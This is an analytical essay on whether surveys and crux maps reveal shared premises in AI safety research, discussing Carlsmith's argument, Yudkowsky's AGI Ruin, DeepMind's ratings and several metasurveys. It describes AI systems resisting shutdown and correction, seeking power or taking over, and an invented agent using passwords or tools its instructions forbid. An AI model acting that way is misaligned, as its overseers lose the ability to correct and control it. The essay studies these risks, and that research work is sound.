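# Do surveys and crux maps reveal the assumptions AI safety researchers share?

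## What counts as exposing a shared assumption

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some researchers think that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, while others in and around the field think this is very unlikely. Opinion surveys and crux maps have become common ways to study these views. An opinion survey asks many people the same questions and reports the spread of their answers. A crux is a claim that people disagree about and that would change their view of the main question if it were settled. A crux map is a diagram, list or model that links disputed claims to the conclusions that depend on them. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a crux map in 2019, and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes in 2023 by bringing together people with high and low estimates of the risk.

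Surveys and crux maps deal mostly with disagreement. But researchers who disagree about the size of the risk may still reason from the same premises, and if one of those premises is false, nobody in the group has much occasion to notice. The two methods may expose such premises, because a survey can put a plain statement to a whole field and show that almost nobody rejects it. Or they may mostly miss them, because the people who write the questions and draw the maps start from known disputes, so a belief that everyone holds never comes up. Deciding which is right requires some familiarity with the argument that would contain the premises, and a standard for what counts as exposing one.

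### The argument and its vocabulary

A leading version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And that model represents reasonably well what would follow from gaining power over people.
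2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
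6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them. Carlsmith's estimate was roughly 5 percent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. In 2021 he gave the first premise about 65 percent, which implies a probability of about 8 percent that the other five would all hold if the first did.

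Carlsmith's six numbered claims do not cover everything the argument assumes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes through the same reasoning and lists somewhat different claims. One of its preconditions, which Carlsmith's list does not include, is that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and aware of whether they are in training or in use. Two careful people can divide the same argument into different claims, and each version will leave some assumptions unstated.

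The premises rely on several ideas with technical names, two of which come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In a footnote he limits the thesis to logical possibility, leaving open how easy it would be in practice to give a machine a chosen goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. An agent that wants anything in the future has a reason to still exist then (self-preservation) and to keep wanting it (what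 Bostrom calls goal-content integrity). He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals to win the trust of others. Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence to get from "its objectives are flawed" to "it seeks power".

Premise 3, on the difficulty of building safe systems, draws on two more ideas. One is *Complexity of value*. A reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on aligning AI with human aims, explains it as the claim that no short description of what people want would work as the goal of an AI that had to act on it without consulting people further. The page divides the claim into three parts: what people value consists of many independent facts, no simple principle compresses them, and small omissions are ruinous, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might produce none of the value instead of 95 percent of it.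 According to the page, nobody can establish the claim for certain without first settling some questions about the nature of morality.

Goodhart's curse arises when a powerful system maximizes an imperfect measure of value. Even if the measure is right on average, the outcomes that score highest tend to be ones it overrates. *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the statistical half of the idea with ten possible actions. Five are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a typical error of 2. The other five are each worth −20, with a typical error of 100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90 percent of the time, because the least accurate estimates produce the highest numbers. A more capable system searches more options and so has more chances to find an error. According to the same page, nobody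 has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

The field cares about corrigibility because flaws in a system's goals would matter less if people could always correct it afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, introduced the problem in 2014. The abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014) defines an AI system as corrigible if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. The researchers examined several designs for a shutdown button and judged that none met all their requirements. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Rubi Hudson still found no specification in the literature for goals that are both corrigible and competitive with ordinary ones, and offered a method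 for constructing them.

Goal-directedness is the slipperiest of these terms. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They turn the definition into a number:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full use of its abilities − random score)

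Suppose that random play earns 10 points on a task, a model earns 16, and its performance on the separate parts of the task suggests that it could have earned 20. Its goal-directedness is then 0.6, because it gained 6 of the 10 points available above random play. A weak model that does its best scores 1. Carlsmith's agentic planning instead concerns whether a system chooses its actions by consulting a model of the world. Two researchers could therefore both agree that "future AI will be goal-directed" while one meant effort and the other meant planning.

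There is also no established way to find out what goal a system has, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. One of their experiments shows the difficulty. They asked a language model to move through a small maze to a goal square. In one version, they left a key in the maze but removed the door it would have opened. The model reached the goal in nearly every run, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its steps off the best route led towards the key. Its behavior alone hardly shows whether getting the key was one of its goals.

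### What a survey measures and what a crux is for

A survey measures how particular people answered a particular wording at a particular time, and the wording can matter a great deal. Carlsmith quotes expert forecasts, which he dates to 2017, of what machines would be able to do by 2066. The median chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was above 30 percent or above 50 percent, depending on how the question was worded. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3 percent or 10 percent. Carlsmith warned against giving the specific numbers much weight. Ordinary multiple-choice questions are also limited as a way to study assumptions because they record the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Two people who both tick "agree" may have different reasons, and one of them may never have thought about the statement before.

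Searching for cruxes is a way to find out how people reach their conclusions. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, developed a procedure for this called double crux, which Duncan Sabien wrote up in 2016. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about. B is a crux for both of them if the person who believes A would give it up if B proved false, and the person who denies A would accept it if B proved true.

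A small example, with invented people, shows the five steps. Maya and Tom work at a software company whose AI agent writes code overnight.

1. They find a disagreement. Maya thinks that the company should pay someone to watch the agent at night, and Tom thinks that it should not. This is claim A.
2. They make it concrete. They settle on this agent, on the company's main code, between ten at night and six in the morning, for the next three months.
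3. They look for double cruxes, first alone and then together. Maya's list includes deleted data and the agent getting around blocked permissions. Tom's includes cost, false alarms and, again, blocked permissions. The overlap gives them claim B: the agent will sometimes use a password or tool that its instructions rule out. Maya expects this and Tom doesn't.
4. They "resonate", CFAR's word for imagining that B has come out one way or the other and checking whether they would really change their minds. Tom pictures a single violation in a thousand runs and finds that he still wouldn't pay for the night shift. They amend B to at least one violation in a hundred runs.
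5. They repeat the search for something more basic beneath B, or they go and test it. Here a test is easy: give the agent 500 tasks with a permission blocked, and count.

Sabien counts it as progress when the two people find B, even before they settle whether it is true, because they now both believe that if B, then A, and if not B, then not A. Double crux therefore puts one shared belief into words, but it gives people no special way to find out what that belief rests on. Maya and Tom both move from "the agent breaks rules" to "pay someone to watch it", which works only if a person on watch would notice a violation in time to stop it. Neither mentions this assumption, since neither doubts it. The fourth step could have exposed it if one of them had pictured the night shift in more detail, and sometimes that will happen. But the instructions steer people towards claims that their partner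 is likely to dispute.

According to the write-up, the search for cruxes is the weakest part of the teaching, and a person's view may rest on eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. In *Double Crux*, the version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels the status of his account "Preliminary/tentative". The procedure also requires both parties to share the belief that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it.

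### Four tests

The premises behind an argument about AI risk fall into three groups: disputed, shared and argued for, and shared but unexamined.

Disputed premises, such as instrumental convergence, are the easiest to find. Several researchers have offered theorems to show that artificial agents will tend to seek power, and David Thorstad challenges these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

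A shared assumption is a premise that nearly everyone in a group accepts when reasoning about AI risk, and the group may have good arguments for it. Orthogonality, for example, has already received plenty of attention. Bostrom considered whether it depends on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and described three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. Stuart Armstrong then devoted a paper, *General Purpose Intelligence*, to defending a narrower version. A survey finding that 95 percent of safety researchers accept orthogonality would be a useful measure of consensus, but it would hardly expose a hidden assumption.

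An unexamined assumption is a shared assumption that the group has not stated or has not argued for. It is hard to be certain of any example, because anyone who writes one down has begun to examine it. A fair candidate is the idea that a machine's objectives are separate from its abilities and its picture of the world. Carlsmith relies on concepts of this kind, and he lists muddiness about them among the top ways he thinks such arguments might mislead. Because of that caveat, the idea is not unexamined for him, but it probably still is for a field that goes on using the concepts without discussing them.

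It follows that "the survey exposed a shared assumption" is a stronger claim than it sounds. Four things have to be true.

1. Somebody put the premise into words, in a sentence definite enough for a person to deny. "AI will be goal-directed" falls short as long as the term can mean effort to one reader and planning to another.
2. Somebody measured agreement with it. An author's impression that "everyone thinks this" is a hypothesis about the group. A measurement has a question, a set of respondents and a date.
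3. The people concerned had not already recognized it as an assumption. Whoever wrote the survey question must have thought of the premise beforehand, so the test applies to the group at large. Evidence would have to come from what its members wrote or said earlier.
4. Its denial would change the conclusion. Such a premise is a critical assumption. In a chain like Carlsmith's, cutting one premise from 95 to 90 percent lowers the final figure by about a twentieth of itself, while cutting it to nearly zero takes the final figure to nearly zero as well.

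The third test is the hardest to pass because it requires evidence that something was missing from people's thinking, and a questionnaire that supplies the statement cannot provide that. The fourth is complicated to apply because Carlsmith says his argument is only one version of the worry about AI, so someone who gives up one of his premises may keep the conclusion for other reasons. The sound way to apply this test is to ask people what their estimate would be if the premise were false.

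Suppose the agent at Maya and Tom's company broke the rules in 9 of the 500 runs, more than one in a hundred, and 34 of the company's 40 engineers, including Tom, now favor a night watch. A manager reads the notes of the conversation and writes down the missing sentence: "A person on watch would notice a violation in time to stop it." This meets the first test, though the sentence came from the manager rather than the double crux. She then polls the engineers, and 37 of the 40 agree with the sentence, which meets the second test.

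If the manager stopped there, she could report a consensus but not a discovery. The third test requires evidence from before the poll. A month earlier, she had asked everyone to write down, in their own words, what would have to be true for a night watch to be worth the money. Only 2 of the 40 mentioned whether the watcher would notice anything, and the question does not appear in the company's safety documents. For the fourth test, she asks the 34 supporters to suppose that the watcher would miss most violations, and 29 of them withdraw their support.

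Those numbers show that the company has exposed a shared assumption. The watcher may well notice everything, since a premise can be true even if nobody has examined it. Changing one of the numbers would change the conclusion. If 30 engineers had named the watcher's attention a month earlier, the company would have learned from the poll only what its staff already knew. If only 2 of the 34 had withdrawn their support, the assumption would have been real and unexamined, but it would have mattered little.

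## The case that surveys show a field what it takes for granted

The manager in the night-watch example could settle the matter with one poll question because she had already identified the unstated assumption. AI risk researchers have nobody to identify theirs for them. They mostly argue about conclusions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it might come, and a person's answer reveals little about how they reached it.

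Surveys look most promising as a way to show a field what it takes for granted. Survey designers can break the argument for AI risk into separate statements and ask researchers to accept or reject each one. Researchers then have to take a position on statements they would normally skip to get to the part they like arguing about. Their answers show which premises the whole group accepts and which ones divide it. Surveys can also correct a group's mistaken beliefs about what its members think. Researchers tend not to defend a premise when they think their readers already accept it, and survey results can show them that their readers don't.

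The evidence for this view comes from an exercise at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and from several metasurveys, which ask people both to give their own view and to predict their colleagues' answers.

### Eight researchers rate 43 arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives his reasons in 43 numbered points, which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that people can. Some of the points are technical claims about how training works, and others are complaints about the people who work on the problem.

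In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team rated each of the 43 arguments in Yudkowsky's list on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree", and added comments. They gave their own opinions and did not claim to represent DeepMind. All eight had read the list at some point, but some rated the full arguments while others rated summaries of a sentence or two. The team apologized for some inevitable misrepresentation in the summaries.

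Nine arguments drew the most agreement. In plainer words, and with Yudkowsky's numbering, they are:

- Item 1: AI will not stop at human ability, and it will be able to learn from less evidence than people need.
- Item 2: A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could easily take over, given some ordinary way of influencing the world.
- Item 8: The methods that AI finds for solving the problems people care about will also work on problems that people would rather it left alone.
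- Item 14: Some problems may first show up only when a system is already in a position to do great harm.
- Item 16: Training a system on an exact, simple goal does not produce a system that has that goal.
- Item 18: Nobody has a reliable way to calculate whether an AI's output is aligned.
- Item 23: Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, goes against the grain of reasoning from consequences.
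- Item 28: A powerful AI will consider options that people cannot foresee.
- Item 36: People can contain only fairly weak AGI, because its operators are themselves a security weakness.

The team singled out four arguments it most rejected. One was that safety requires a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a large task an aligned AI would carry out to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The team agreed that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but rejected the idea that a few actors must end it with a single unilateral action. The other three were that alignment researchers confuse building a corrigible AI with building one that pursues human values on its own authority, that nobody knows how to train people to spot lethal problems for themselves, and that a world likely to survive would have a plan by now.

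Sixteen arguments split the team. The eight disagreed, for example, about whether the world could decide not to build AGI, whether narrow systems would be enough, and whether a powerful AI would think in concepts alien to people. The other fourteen arguments fell in between.

These researchers accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of the technical problem, which an outsider who knew only that they disagreed with him might not have guessed. Their clearest disagreements were mainly with his view of strategy and of the research community. The team also used the split items to write down seven cruxes, including whether AI's abilities will increase smoothly and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes capable of advanced deception. It then used the cruxes to list research directions, such as better ways to monitor what systems can do. A debate about the overall probability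 of ruin would probably not have produced these useful results.

The comments on item 1 come closest to showing a shared assumption. A rater who strongly agreed with the item added that it was possibly "a major source of disagreement with broader ML community". The eight would have been unlikely to find such a premise by looking for cruxes within the team. Asking everyone to rate it prompted one of them to point out that outsiders might not accept it. That is one person's guess, and only outsiders' own answers could confirm it.

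Of the 43 items, only items 18, 28 and 36 drew no comments, and all three are among the nine with the most agreement. People may have found these claims too obvious to discuss, or may not have stopped to think about them. The three items are therefore a sensible place to start looking for beliefs that the team held without having argued for them, though the team may have argued for them elsewhere.

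### What an "agree" was worth

People often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how serious its implications were, and many of these cases ended up with middling ratings. The team thought it would have been better to collect two scores, one for the statement and one for what it implies about the risk.

Item 23 shows why. It was among the items with the most agreement, yet the team's own work focused on building corrigible systems, which Yudkowsky seemed to think his statement ruled out, and the team expected that the difficulties could be surmountable. One rater accepted that corrigibility conflicts with reasoning purely from consequences, but rejected the further view, which the rater attributed to Yudkowsky, that everything tends towards that kind of reasoning. Another thought that people could avoid building systems that reason this way. A reader who saw only the agreement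 score might conclude that the team had little hope for corrigible AI. A second score would have corrected that impression, and it would have come close to the test of whether denying a premise changes the conclusion.

The wording may also explain some of the agreement. Item 2 concerns an AI with "sufficiently high" powers, and one person who agreed with it remarked that the statement depended heavily on that phrase. It is hard to deny that a capable enough AI could take over. A rater made a similar point about item 3, the claim that people will have to get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of intelligence. The rater wrote that this is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction. In that case, the group's agreement with it reveals little about what they assume.

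Readers also can't tell which ratings came from the same person, because the team sorted each row from agree to disagree. Suppose that four of the eight raters accepted item 4 (the world can't just decide not to build AGI) and four accepted item 5 (narrow AI won't be enough). These could be the same four people, in which case half the team would see neither way out. They could also be two separate groups, in which case everyone would see one way out but they would disagree about which. The comments help a little. One rater accepted item 5 on the assumption that item 4 was true, and some agreement with items 8 and 9 depends on item 5.

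Eight people is also a very small number. If 80 percent of a large group accept a premise, eight members picked at random would all accept it about 17 percent of the time (0.8^8). Unanimity on the DeepMind team would therefore be weak evidence of a consensus in the field even if the eight had been drawn from it at random, and they were colleagues on one team.

In a later comment, Krakovna said she was glad she had run the exercise. She had not repeated the survey, but thought the pattern of agreement probably still held for the team or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement. By then the team was working on basically all of the research directions it had listed. She still wanted someone to run a version with two separate scores. She had also hoped that other groups would rate the same arguments, but as far as she could see none had, although a few people had asked for her template. Without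 other groups' ratings, nobody could compare the DeepMind team's shared premises with anyone else's. A numbered list does at least let people return to the same claims years later, as *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* did in April of that year.

### Yudkowsky had already written the sentences

A critic could say that the survey exposed nothing, because Yudkowsky had already stated the premises. The eight raters only reported what they thought of them.

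The critic could add that the raters rated only the items Yudkowsky chose. He took orthogonality and instrumental convergence for granted, and in *AGI Ruin* he told readers who did not see for themselves why these were true that they needed "a different introduction than this one". He said this in his preliminary remarks, which he gave negative numbers to separate them from the main list. The two ideas therefore never became items and nobody at DeepMind rated them, although they are among the best-known foundations of the argument. According to a later essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, *AGI Ruin* also stresses specific technical problems over the basics. The later essay instead sets out ten points that are more basic. The first is that AI capable of science and engineering is likely to vastly outperform human intelligence immediately or very quickly once it exists. This claim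 is much stronger than Yudkowsky's item 1, so a rater can agree with item 1 and still reject this claim. One DeepMind rater agreed with item 1 but rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous.

One rater's comment directly supports the critic, because it shows that this rater, at least, had already examined the premises they agreed with. In item 41, Yudkowsky says that reading his list cannot turn someone into a core alignment researcher, because such a person has to be able to write it. The rater replied that they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, and that the list did not seem particularly useful compared with what already existed.

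The best reply is that writing a premise down is a separate task from finding out who believes it, and an outsider can do the writing. Yudkowsky's list set out his own beliefs, but nobody could have learned from it that eight people at DeepMind would largely accept item 2 and reject item 6. An outsider may even be the best person to write such a list, because people who share a premise have little reason to spell it out to each other.

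The raters also found that several of Yudkowsky's arguments that look independent rest on one premise, a connection he had not listed as a separate point. They found it by going through his list one argument at a time and explaining their ratings. They objected to the idea of a pivotal act at item 6, where he states it openly, and again at items 11 and 30. Those two items appear to be about training an AI in a safe environment and about whether people can check an AI's output. But both concern what it would take to "save the world", which the raters took to presuppose the same decisive act by a small group.

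That is a success for the method, but the premise was Yudkowsky's, and most of the team did not share it. The exercise offers some candidates for premises that the eight did share, but little evidence that anyone had overlooked them.

### Asking people what their colleagues think

In a metasurvey, respondents say whether they agree with each statement and predict how many of their colleagues will agree. The difference between the average prediction and the actual result measures how well the group knows its own views.

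At the night-watch company, 37 of the 40 engineers agreed that a person on watch would notice a violation in time. Suppose the manager had also asked each of them to guess that number. An average guess of 36 would mean that the engineers knew they shared the belief, so nobody would bother to defend it in a meeting. An average guess of 15 would mean that most of them thought they were in a minority, and they might waste time arguing for something that nearly everyone already accepted. Overestimating agreement could do more damage. If only 5 engineers held the belief but the average guess was 30, someone could base a proposal on it without realizing that most of the others would reject it.

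In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers observe that some views in any community have the status of "received wisdom". People use these views as premises and expect anyone who denies one to give reasons. Bourget and Chalmers argue that received wisdom is more likely to consist of the views most members think are widely held than the views most members actually hold. If most philosophers thought that most of their colleagues were physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical, then a philosopher who denied this would have to argue for her position at length, even if most of her colleagues privately agreed with her. A field could therefore take for granted something that most of its members reject.

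Bourget and Chalmers set out to measure how often philosophers are wrong about each other's views. In November 2009 they invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 did. By early December, 216 members of the same group had also predicted what percentage of respondents would hold each view. The average individual error was about 15 percentage points, as when someone expects an even split and the result is 65 to 35. As a group, they predicted the wrong leading view on four questions and came within 1.2 points of the result on five. The philosophers tended to slightly underestimate how popular their own views were. Bourget and Chalmers later ran a larger survey, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which put 100 questions to 1,785 philosophers and tracked how opinions had changed since 2009.

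*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) brought the design from philosophy into natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. The analysis covered 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who met that description. Respondents could agree or disagree, weakly or fully, but could not choose a neutral middle. They then predicted whether the share of respondents who agreed would fall between 0 and 20 percent, between 20 and 40 percent, and so on.

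These are some of the larger errors from the two metasurveys, with one accurate prediction from each for comparison. The percentages leave out people who did not take a side.

| Group and fieldwork | Statement or view | Predicted support | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers, May to June 2022 | Bigger versions of existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
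| NLP researchers, May to June 2022 | The field should draw more on neighboring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| NLP researchers, May to June 2022 | The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| NLP researchers, May to June 2022 | A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 49% | 51% |
| Philosophers, November to December 2009 | Scientific realism (roughly, successful science describes the world as it is) | 67% | 87% |
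| Philosophers, November to December 2009 | Some statements are true purely because of what their words mean | 50% | 71% |
| Philosophers, November to December 2009 | Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |
| Philosophers, November to December 2009 | Naturalism (roughly, philosophy should fit with natural science) | 67% | 66% |

Respondents to the NLP survey made their largest error when predicting their field's views on the statement about bigger versions of existing methods. They thought the field was evenly divided, but about five in six of those who took a side rejected the statement. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of recent large models may not have reflected what researchers thought. They also warn that when people treat an unsettled premise as settled, their argument fails to convince much of its audience, and researchers can drift into isolated groups with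 different assumptions. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the highest average error, at 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 points for those who were only slightly confident.

In 2022, 58 percent of the same respondents agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and their predictions of how the field would answer were similarly split. Michael and colleagues call this a known controversy and advise researchers not to take either side for granted when they write for the whole field.

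### What alignment researchers got wrong about each other

The metasurvey closest to AI safety comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers from early 2024. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting a form on LessWrong and offering to donate $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible response, so the sample leans towards people who read that site. About 18 percent of respondents said they led or helped lead an alignment organization, and about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. Each respondent rated statements of the form "I think X", and later rated matching statements of the form "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X".

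They made several mistakes about each other:

- Most did not expect AGI within the next five years, but they predicted that the community generally did.
- They predicted that the community would see work on AI's capabilities (making it more powerful) as incompatible with work on alignment. In fact respondents generally denied that the two goals are mutually exclusive. They also generally rejected the statement that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities.
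- Asked which single quality makes a person most effective, they overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. They underestimated the value that colleagues placed on a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and people skills.
- More than 55 percent thought that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field, while they had expected a lukewarm response.

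The respondents were much better at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising, and they predicted the order accurately. The favorites were evaluations, which test what a model can do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside it. Practical methods for improving the behavior of existing kinds of AI came next, then plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, and theoretical work came last.

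Nobody in the survey explained why people know their colleagues' research tastes so well and their timelines so badly. One plausible explanation is that research tastes are visible in what people publish, what funders support and which jobs organizations advertise. Someone's private estimate of when AGI will arrive becomes known only if they talk about it, and those who expect it soon have the most reason to do so. Michael and colleagues describe a similar distortion in NLP, where discussion on social media can amplify voices that are already prominent or controversial.

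The finding about capabilities is hard to interpret because the respondents' reasons are unclear. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, so most cared about its pace. Berg and colleagues interpret the answers to mean that alignment researchers don't expect their own work to add much to capabilities research, because it is already moving so fast. But respondents could also have rejected the statements because safer systems are often more useful, or because "mutually exclusive" is too strong. We can't tell from the multiple-choice answers which explanation is right. Berg and colleagues also say they prefer neglected approaches to alignment, and they read several of the results as support for pursuing more of them. They have published the anonymous data, so others can check their conclusions.

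### Ignorance or false belief?

Some of these errors may be smaller than they look. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will probably guess somewhere near the middle, which pulls the average prediction towards 50 percent and makes any lopsided result look like a surprise. If the NLP respondents had picked their ranges at random, their average prediction would have been 50 percent support for every statement. They would have been wrong by 33 points on bigger versions of existing methods and 32 points on neighboring sciences, while the real errors were 30 and 29 points. The averages for the two most striking results are therefore close to what blind guessing would produce, and Michael and colleagues note that predictions about bigger models varied a lot from person to person. For the survey of philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers wrote in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*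 that they had considered a prize for the best predictor but decided against it, partly to avoid encouraging people to guess when they had no idea.

Ignorance can't explain all of these errors, though. On aesthetic value, the philosophers' average guess was on the wrong side of 50 percent and further from it than the true figure was. Half of the NLP respondents who took a side thought that most research on building explainable models was on the wrong track, but the average prediction was only 36 percent. Only 11 percent of respondents put support for drawing on neighboring sciences in the correct range of 80 to 100 percent, when random guessing among the five ranges would have put 20 percent of them there. Some people may have been reluctant to choose an extreme answer, but the result still looks more like a mistaken belief than ignorance.

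The AE Studio results are harder to interpret in this respect because respondents rated how strongly they agreed that "the alignment community as a whole" believed something, rather than predicting a percentage. A person might choose "somewhat agree" because they thought 60 percent of their colleagues held the view firmly, or that nearly everyone held it weakly. The mismatch on AGI timelines shows that respondents were wrong about which way their community leaned, but gives little idea of how far wrong they were.

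### Are these premises of the risk argument?

Alignment researchers could be badly mistaken about each other without reasoning from a hidden premise about AI. How much they think their colleagues value intelligence has no bearing on whether AI will seek power. Carlsmith's first premise was about what would be possible by 2070, so a researcher could be quite wrong about how many colleagues expected AGI within five years and have no reason to change how likely they think that premise is. The question about capabilities is about how to do alignment research, not whether AI is dangerous.

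Bourget and Chalmers' idea of received wisdom provides the best answer. People decide which premises to defend partly by guessing what their audience already accepts. An alignment researcher in early 2024 who believed the community expected AGI within five years could have justified a rushed research plan by remarking that time was short. They would have seen no need to argue the point, though many readers would have disagreed. Similarly, a researcher might have dropped a good idea for alignment research because it could also make AI more capable and they expected colleagues to disapprove. Michael and colleagues describe such a case in NLP, where an early-career researcher avoids an important topic after wrongly concluding that the community doesn't value it. A mistaken belief about colleagues can therefore leave a premise unexamined, even when the belief itself is not a premise about AI.

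The argument is plausible, but evidence linking people's predictions to their published arguments is still missing. Though Bourget and Chalmers present the link as likely, none of the three metasurveys compared people's predictions with the premises they left undefended in their papers. One test would be to count how many alignment papers from 2024 relied on the statement about AGI within five years without giving a reason for it.

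A metasurvey also produces no surprise when everyone believes a premise and knows that everyone else does, because predicted agreement will match actual agreement. The figures could still be informative, since both should be close to 100 percent for a premise that a field takes for granted. But somebody would have to put the premise on the questionnaire. Michael and colleagues wanted questions on which people seemed to see themselves as part of a majority "taking something for granted". They also wanted issues that people often discussed and publicly disagreed about, which would tend to exclude a premise that nobody had thought to question. The statement with the most agreement in their survey, at 89 percent, was that NLP research had so far been good for the world. Respondents had predicted a figure more than 15 points lower, so they did not know how common this view was among them.

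The clearest challenge to a taken-for-granted idea in the NLP survey came from the comments. In the survey, 36 percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected to the phrasing. They wrote that AI systems should not be discussed as if they had the agency to make decisions, because every such "decision" goes back to choices that people made about training data, design and deployment. Much of the argument for AI risk treats AI systems as agents that choose their actions, and these researchers did not accept that premise. Michael and colleagues had not asked about it, and learned of the objection because they had given respondents space to comment. From the ratings alone, they could not have distinguished these respondents from those who simply thought a catastrophe unlikely.

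## The case that crux maps leave shared assumptions out

The NLP researchers who objected to talk of AI "decisions" could do so because a question about something else had accidentally included the premise. Searching for cruxes exposes fewer premises by accident. People who do it start with two people or camps who disagree and ask which claims explain the disagreement. A claim that both sides accept can't explain it, so they pass over that claim even if both sides' conclusions depend on it.

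A crux is disputed by definition, so practicing double crux only makes two people better at finding claims they dispute. Changing who takes part can reveal shared assumptions, since a premise that every alignment researcher accepts may be a crux between them and somebody else.

The argument is sound about cruxes, but mapmakers can put other things on a map too. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's August 2019 diagram is a useful practical example because they wrote down some of what they had left out.

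### Fifteen questions and four premises

Cottier and Shah published the diagram with a commentary, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. They wanted to help researchers find their disagreements and discuss them more productively. Other writers had already made many arguments for AI risk, but Cottier and Shah thought the discussion lacked a clear account of why someone would favor one over another.

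The commentary covers 15 hypotheses, each worded as a question. On the diagram, arrows connect the hypotheses to arguments, scenarios and research approaches. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", with reasoning beside them. An arrow means that one claim is evidence for another or is more loosely related to it, not that the second follows logically from the first. Cottier and Shah tell readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagree with the reasoning next to it.

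One question is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent that pursues its goals without limit. Readers who answer yes have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a mathematical proof that a system is safe. Those who answer no may expect "comprehensive AI services" instead, a broad collection of specialized systems that can together do what people expect of an AGI. Others may put off answering because they think nobody understands agency well enough yet.

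Cottier and Shah set out to cover only part of the field. They chose ideas that were closely connected to the problem of AI systems working against people, and that someone had explained well enough for them to find plausible. They also preferred recently discussed topics whose key hypotheses were still obscure. In a caveat, they named four premises that they considered important but "apparently uncontroversial" among people who work on AI safety: the orthogonality thesis, the complexity of value, Goodhart's curse, and the deployment of AI in a "catastrophe-sensitive context", roughly one where its failure could lead to catastrophe.

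None of the four is among the 15 hypotheses, although some of the 15 rely on them. One hypothesis is that a corrigible AI would tend to correct its own flaws, so small errors in its design would shrink over time. According to the commentary, people who find this weak probably worry more about threats based on Goodhart's curse. The curse therefore affects how a reader should weigh that hypothesis, but the list has no question where a reader could reject the curse itself.

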